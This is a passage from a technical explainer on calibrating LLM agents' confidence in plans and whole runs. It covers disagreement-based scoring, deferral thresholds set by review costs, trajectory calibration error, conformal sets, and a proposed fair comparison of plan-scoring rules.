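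The developer runs the agent on tasks with known answers and records the assessors' scores for every executed plan, along with whether the result met the sub-goal. A calibration map then converts a level of disagreement into a probability of success. The simplest map sorts plans into bins and uses the success rate in each bin. Take 200 invented plans:

| Disagreement | Plans | Successes | Success rate | After isotonic regression |
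|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60 | 45 | 75% | 75% |
| Fairly low | 60 | 39 | 65% | 65% |
| Fairly high | 40 | 12 | 30% | 35% |
| Highest | 40 | 16 | 40% | 35% |

The most disputed plans did better than the slightly less disputed ones, but with 40 plans in each bin this could easily be chance. Isotonic regression never gives a more disputed plan a higher probability of success than a less disputed one. It merges neighbouring bins that are out of order, so the last two become one bin with 28 successes in 80 plans. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues used on coding agents, fits a smooth curve instead. It has only two parameters, so it needs less data, but it can fit badly if the true relationship has another shape.

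The developer then freezes the map and has to test it on different tasks. Plans from one run share a question and most of their notes, so splitting them between the two halves of the data would make the map look more reliable than it is. Because of this overlap, 200 plans from 40 tasks are also weaker evidence than 200 plans from 200 tasks. Even if all the plans were independent, the 35% would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

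A recalibration map does not need many labelled runs. Lin and colleagues fitted maps to an agent's stated confidence using different numbers of labelled runs. The recalibrated estimates beat the raw ones in about three quarters of resamples with 25 runs and in almost all with 200. The extra labels improved calibration but not discrimination.

The map also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, temperature or rubric. Once the system starts holding plans back, it no longer collects outcomes for those plans. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such interventions during an evaluation, or correcting for the missing outcomes. In regular use, a system could still collect some of these outcomes by executing a small random share of the doubtful plans whose failure would be harmless.

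### Setting the threshold

Suppose the system executes the 120 plans with lower disagreement and defers the other 80.

| | Execute all | Defer the disputed plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plans executed | 200 | 120 |
| Successes | 112 | 84 |
| Failures | 88 | 36 |
| Success rate among executed plans | 56% | 70% |

Deferral catches 52 of the 88 failures but also holds back 28 plans that would have worked. Used as a yes-or-no warning, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.67. The success rate among executed plans rises by 14 points, but the number of successes falls from 112 to 84 unless the system does something useful with the deferred plans. The success rate for executed plans is therefore hard to interpret without the share of plans deferred.

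Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on costs. Let p be the calibrated probability of success, L the cost of executing a plan that fails, and c the cost of having a person review it. If the review always prevents the failure, the system should execute the plan when

(1 − p) · L < c, or p > 1 − c/L

This is a version of Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. If a failure counts as a loss of 10 units, the total losses for the 200 plans are as follows.

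| Cost of one review | Execute all | Review the disputed plans | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 880 | 520 | 400 |
| 4 | 880 | 680 | 800 |
| 7 | 880 | 920 | 1,400 |

The disagreement score changes the best policy only when a review costs between 30% and 65% of what a failure costs. The system should review every plan if reviews cost less than that, and none if they cost more. When a review costs 4 units, using the score saves 120 units compared with reviewing every plan, which is the best policy without the score. The saving is 0.6 units per plan, so scoring a plan must cost less than that to be worthwhile.

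Reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewed plans still fail at a rate e, a review is worthwhile only when 1 − p is greater than e + c/L. With reviews at 4 units and e at 20%, reviewing the disputed plans brings the total to 840, slightly better than 880. If e is 30%, the total is 920, and executing everything would be better. Plans that divide the assessors may well be hard for a person too, so the developer should measure e on disputed plans.

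The threshold should depend on the action. If a failed search carries a loss of 5 units and a review carries a loss of 4, the threshold is 0.20 and the system should run even the disputed searches. If an email to the wrong recipient carries a loss of 100 units, the threshold is 0.96 and a person should check both groups.

### Choosing a response

Review is only one possible response to doubt. Lin and colleagues compare responses by their intervention advantage, a quantity from earlier work on agent oversight:

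advantage of a response = expected utility with the response − expected utility of continuing

Two plans with the same 35% chance of success can therefore call for different responses when only one of them has a good alternative. In the running example, the agent needs the year the northern bridge opened and proposes to search Wikipedia again, although two of the three assessors have a record of that search failing.

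*Choosing another candidate* takes the least extra work, because the system has already written and scored the alternatives. One alternative might be to look in the archive of the company that owns the bridge. Switching doesn't help if all nine candidates share a false assumption, such as that someone has published the year online. The calibration map may also be less accurate for a fallback plan if the developer fitted it only to top-ranked plans.

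*Gathering missing information* suits disagreements that come from different notes. Here the system can show the third assessor the failed search and ask for a new score, which takes one model call. It could also check whether the archive has a page on the bridge before planning a longer search there.

*Replanning* is better when every candidate looks poor or, as in the Theranos run, the sub-goal itself is the problem. But it uses up some of the limited rounds, and a model with the same notes may write the same plans again.

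*Asking a person* works best when that person has the missing information. The user can say whether "opened" means opened to trains or to cars, but probably doesn't know the year. Lin and colleagues describe a rule under which the system picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the reduction is worth the interruption. If the southern bridge is older under both meanings of "opened", the system has no reason to ask which one the user meant.

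The agent should *stop* when none of the other options has a positive expected value. An agent asked to recover eleven records when only five ever existed should return the five and explain why there are no more.

These choices get worse as the run goes on. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where a built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. They counted a step as an error if it increased that number. On average, agents using Qwen3.5-9B made their first error about 35% of the way through an episode, and agents using Llama-3.1-8B about 20%. At that step, stated confidence in the action averaged about 0.85 for both models.

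In about 60% of the episodes with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of all Qwen's episodes with an error and 8% of Llama's ended in success. The overall success rates imply that about 78% of Qwen's error-free episodes and 71% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate after errors to the steps spent undoing them. Some of the difference probably comes from harder tasks causing both more errors and more failures, but a warning is of little use once the agent has used up its step budget.

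### Why calibrated rounds do not give a calibrated run

With a probability for each plan, it is tempting to multiply them to get the probability for the run. As the coin example from Lin and colleagues showed, this fails when the rounds' outcomes are correlated. For two rounds with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the exact probability that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

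For the coin, the probability that both rounds succeed is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which is 0.5 when both rounds need heads (ρ = 1) and 0 when they need opposite sides (ρ = −1). If each round succeeds 70% of the time and the correlation ρ is 0.5, both succeed 59.5% of the time, while multiplying the two success rates gives 49%.

On ALFWorld, steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their true success rates underestimated the chance of a run without errors. For Qwen, the product over the first 20 steps was 49%, but the agent completed all 20 without an error 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

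Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidence across steps usually adds a larger error in the other direction. If an agent claims 90% confidence in each of four independent steps but succeeds at each 70% of the time, the product of its claims is 66% and the true chance is 24%. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in chains of four mathematics or general knowledge questions, where the ECE was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, compounded overconfidence accounted for a gap of 0.47, while the correlation accounted for only about 0.05.

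The product also assumes that a single failed step ruins the run. But an agent that finds nothing on Wikipedia can still find the year elsewhere, and an agent can draw the wrong conclusion even when every search meets its sub-goal. It is simpler to estimate the whole run's chance of success at each round and compare those estimates with the final outcomes.

### Checking calibration along the run

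Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which measures how well calibrated an agent's confidence is during its runs. At each checkpoint, such as the end of a round, the agent estimates the probability that the whole run will succeed. TC-ECE is the ECE of these estimates, pooled across all checkpoints and runs.

Pooling has a serious weakness, because opposite errors at different checkpoints can cancel out. In an invented example, an agent always estimates a 60% chance of success. At the first checkpoint, 70 of its 100 runs go on to succeed, and at the fifth, 20 of the 50 runs still going do. The pooled success rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero. But the agent was 10 points underconfident at the first checkpoint and 20 points overconfident at the fifth, where a warning would have been most useful.

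Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step, which is the average estimate minus the success rate. Looking only for the step with the highest ECE can mislead, because small groups produce high values by chance. In their simulation of a perfectly calibrated agent, the worst step typically had 2.2 times the pooled error.

The experiments used four models. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played 512 and 416 ALFWorld episodes, respectively, with a limit of 50 steps per episode. The most important comparison is with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

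| Model and task | Stated confidence, TC-ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC | Step number, TC-ECE | Step number, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted failure far better than the agent's stated confidence did. Successful episodes tend to finish early while failing ones run on towards the limit, so a high step number suggests failure. On HotpotQA, no difference between Qwen's stated confidence and the step number was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's runs were so short and uniform that the step number had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better, although its calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.25.

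All four agents became more overconfident later in their runs. Qwen2.5-32B was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from 12 points underconfident in the first ten steps to 42 points overconfident in the last ten. Llama went from 30 points overconfident early to 83 late, and Gemini from 25 to 61, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Most runs that last this long are failing, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to account for that.

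A single calibration map for all rounds does not fix this. Isotonic regression reduced the TC-ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.13 to 0.03 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Llama's confidence was higher in failing runs than in successful ones. Because the map had to preserve the order of the estimates, the best fit gave every checkpoint an estimate of about 11%. The TC-ECE fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.50, so the estimates were almost perfectly calibrated yet no better than chance at separating successful runs from failing ones.

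The same problem could affect disagreement in EPC-AW. Its agents' private memories are all empty in the first round and can diverge only afterwards, so their scores probably spread out as the run goes on. Long runs also fail more often. Disagreement could then predict failure only because it rises with the round number, which is already available to the system. A calibration map should take the round number as an input, and the developer should check that disagreement still improves the prediction.

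### Features, repeated runs and conformal sets

Other methods estimate success from a whole run or from several runs. *Holistic Trajectory Calibration* (HTC), the method that *Agentic Confidence Calibration* proposes, uses the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. It summarises them in 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how long the run is. A logistic regression then turns the features into a probability:

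p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the list of features, and the developer fits the weights w and constant b to labelled runs. One version drops features that contribute little, which helps when there are only a few hundred runs. Extracting the features costs almost nothing, but the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

On GPQA, the smaller version of HTC had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.14 for the best simple baseline, and an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.65. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE was 0.03 against 0.43, but the AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.64, so much of the gain in ECE probably comes from fitting how rarely the agent succeeds. The baseline used temperature scaling, which in its usual form can pull an overconfident estimate down towards 0.5 but not below it, so it is poorly suited to a task on which most runs fail. None of the main baselines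 used run length alone, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that one should have.

Most measures that compare repeated runs of an agent don't require token probabilities. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on 478 tool-use tasks, most of them customer-service requests. They compared a main run with three further runs of the same task. One measure is the overlap in the kinds of action each run used. If one run searched and used Python while another searched and sent a message, they share one of three kinds of action, for a score of 0.33. For another measure, a separate model judges whether two runs reached the same outcome.

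| Kind of measure | Extra work per task | Average best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's own assessment of the run | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement on actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement on the final message | Three runs and a small language model | 0.60 |
| Agreement on the outcome | Three runs and a judge | 0.69 |

These averages use the best measure of each kind for every model and dataset, which favours kinds with many variants. Three extra runs therefore improved very little on one extra call. Results also varied widely. For GPT-4o-mini on telecom requests, agreement on the outcome had an AUROC of 0.34. The agent succeeded on 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures. For Qwen3.5-9B on the same dataset, the AUROC of one token measure fell from 0.73 to 0.23 when Bouchard and Chauhan changed how they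 combined the steps.

Their closest test to a check before execution kept the conversation fixed and resampled only the next action. On airline requests with GPT-4o-mini, disagreement among those actions had an AUROC of at most 0.59. This result covers only one model and 50 tasks, but it suggests that sampling the next plan may reveal much less than letting whole runs diverge.

*Conformal prediction* offers something the other two methods lack, which is a guarantee that holds for a finite number of labelled tasks. Suppose a developer has 99 tasks with known answers and wants 90% coverage. For each task, the system runs ten times and ranks the different answers by how often they occur. The developer notes the rank of the correct answer. If the correct answer ranks first on 70 tasks, second on 15, third on 6 and lower or nowhere on 8, the calculation is:

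1. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of tasks plus one, and round up. Here this gives 0.9 × 100 = 90.
2. Find the 90th smallest rank. The first two ranks cover 85 tasks and the first three cover 91, so it is 3.
3. On a new task, return the three most common answers.

That set will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is. If more than a tenth of the tasks have no correct answer in any sample, the method can reach 90% only by returning a set with every possible answer. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a robot planner that applies the idea to actions and asks for help when the set of plausible plans is too large.

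The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new task with any of the 99 would not change their joint distribution. Whole tasks from a stable source may satisfy this, but successive rounds of one run do not, because each round depends on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues list guarantees for such sequences as an open problem. Changing the model or search tool also breaks the assumption. The 90% is also an average over tasks, so the method could meet it while covering every easy task and missing most hard ones.

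| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| HTC | Token probabilities and labelled runs | No fixed calibration level on new tasks |
| Agreement among runs | Several complete runs, and labels to get a probability | Nothing |
| Conformal sets | Repeated samples and labelled, exchangeable tasks | Average coverage at the chosen level |

None of the three methods directly measures whether an unexecuted plan can reach its sub-goal. HTC and agreement among runs work only after at least part of the run has happened. A conformal set could consist of candidate plans, but labeling the calibration tasks would require finding out which candidates work, including those the system would never have chosen.

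### What cross-agent scoring costs

Wang and colleagues estimate that EPC-AW roughly doubles token use, but they don't publish the counts behind that estimate. The agents reread their accumulated notes each time they score the plans, and each search adds about 800 to 1,000 tokens to those notes, so the extra token use grows during a run.

The delay depends on the tool and on whether the scoring calls run in parallel. Wang and colleagues report averages of 3 seconds for a model call, 80 seconds for a Google search and 5 seconds for Python. At those speeds, a round with one planning call, one tool call and one diagnosis would take the following times.

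| Tool | No scoring | Six calls in parallel | Six calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | 86 s | 89 s | 104 s |
| Python | 11 s | 14 s | 29 s |

Scoring adds 3% to the time for a round with a Google search if the calls run in parallel. If they run in sequence, it more than doubles the time for a round with Python. These estimates leave out the extra time for writing nine plans instead of one, and parallel calls may slow each other down on a busy server.

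A system could run the full check only before actions that use a lot of resources or are hard to undo, since a failed Wikipedia search may use fewer resources than the scoring that would have prevented it.

### A test at equal compute

The EPC-AW experiments would be a fairer test of IPS if they also compared it with a spread penalty and a single self-score, and gave every rule the same nine candidates and six scoring calls per round.

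| Rule | Use of the six calls | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-score | The Planner scores the plans six times in different orders | Highest average |
| MSA | Each of three assessors scores them twice in different orders | Highest mean |
| Spread rule | The same calls as MSA | Highest mean minus half a standard deviation |
| IPS | Each assessor scores them once and predicts its peers' scores once | Highest IPS score |

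Calls can differ in length, so the developer should also count tokens and give any rule that uses fewer an extra scoring call. For the spread rule, each assessor's two scores should be averaged first, so that the penalty applies to differences between assessors. The test would then go as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into a fitting set and a test set, and fix the model, tools, prompts and rule for breaking ties.
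2. Save the state of the system at a random round of each task. From that state, execute the plan each rule chooses and one candidate picked at random. People who have the answer key judge whether each result met its sub-goal.
3. On the fitting set, fit a calibration map from each rule's score to success, using the randomly picked plans. On the test set, calculate ECE and AUROC for all four rules on the same random plans. This prevents a rule from looking good only because it selected easy plans to be tested on.
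4. Compare these results with a baseline that uses only the round number, and report the signed gap separately for early and late rounds.
5. Run every test task from beginning to end under each rule and report the success rate. Do this first without CESR, so that differences in the number of written constraints can't affect the comparison, and then with it.
6. Let each rule defer the same share of plans, such as 40%, and report how many failures it catches and how many working plans it holds back.

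The margins of error should come from resampling whole tasks and refitting the calibration map on each resample. When Lin and colleagues did this for their HotpotQA runs, the intervals for the fitted estimates became about twice as wide.

The test also needs enough tasks. Suppose two rules have different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, and one has a success rate five percentage points higher. Detecting that difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level takes about 630 tasks. Wang and colleagues compared IPS with MSA on 552 tasks.

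If the spread rule does as well as IPS, the predictions about peers are not worth collecting. If six self-scores do as well as either, the system doesn't need separate assessors for choosing plans. If a rule completes more tasks but its scores rank the random plans no better than chance, those scores don't help decide when to call a person.
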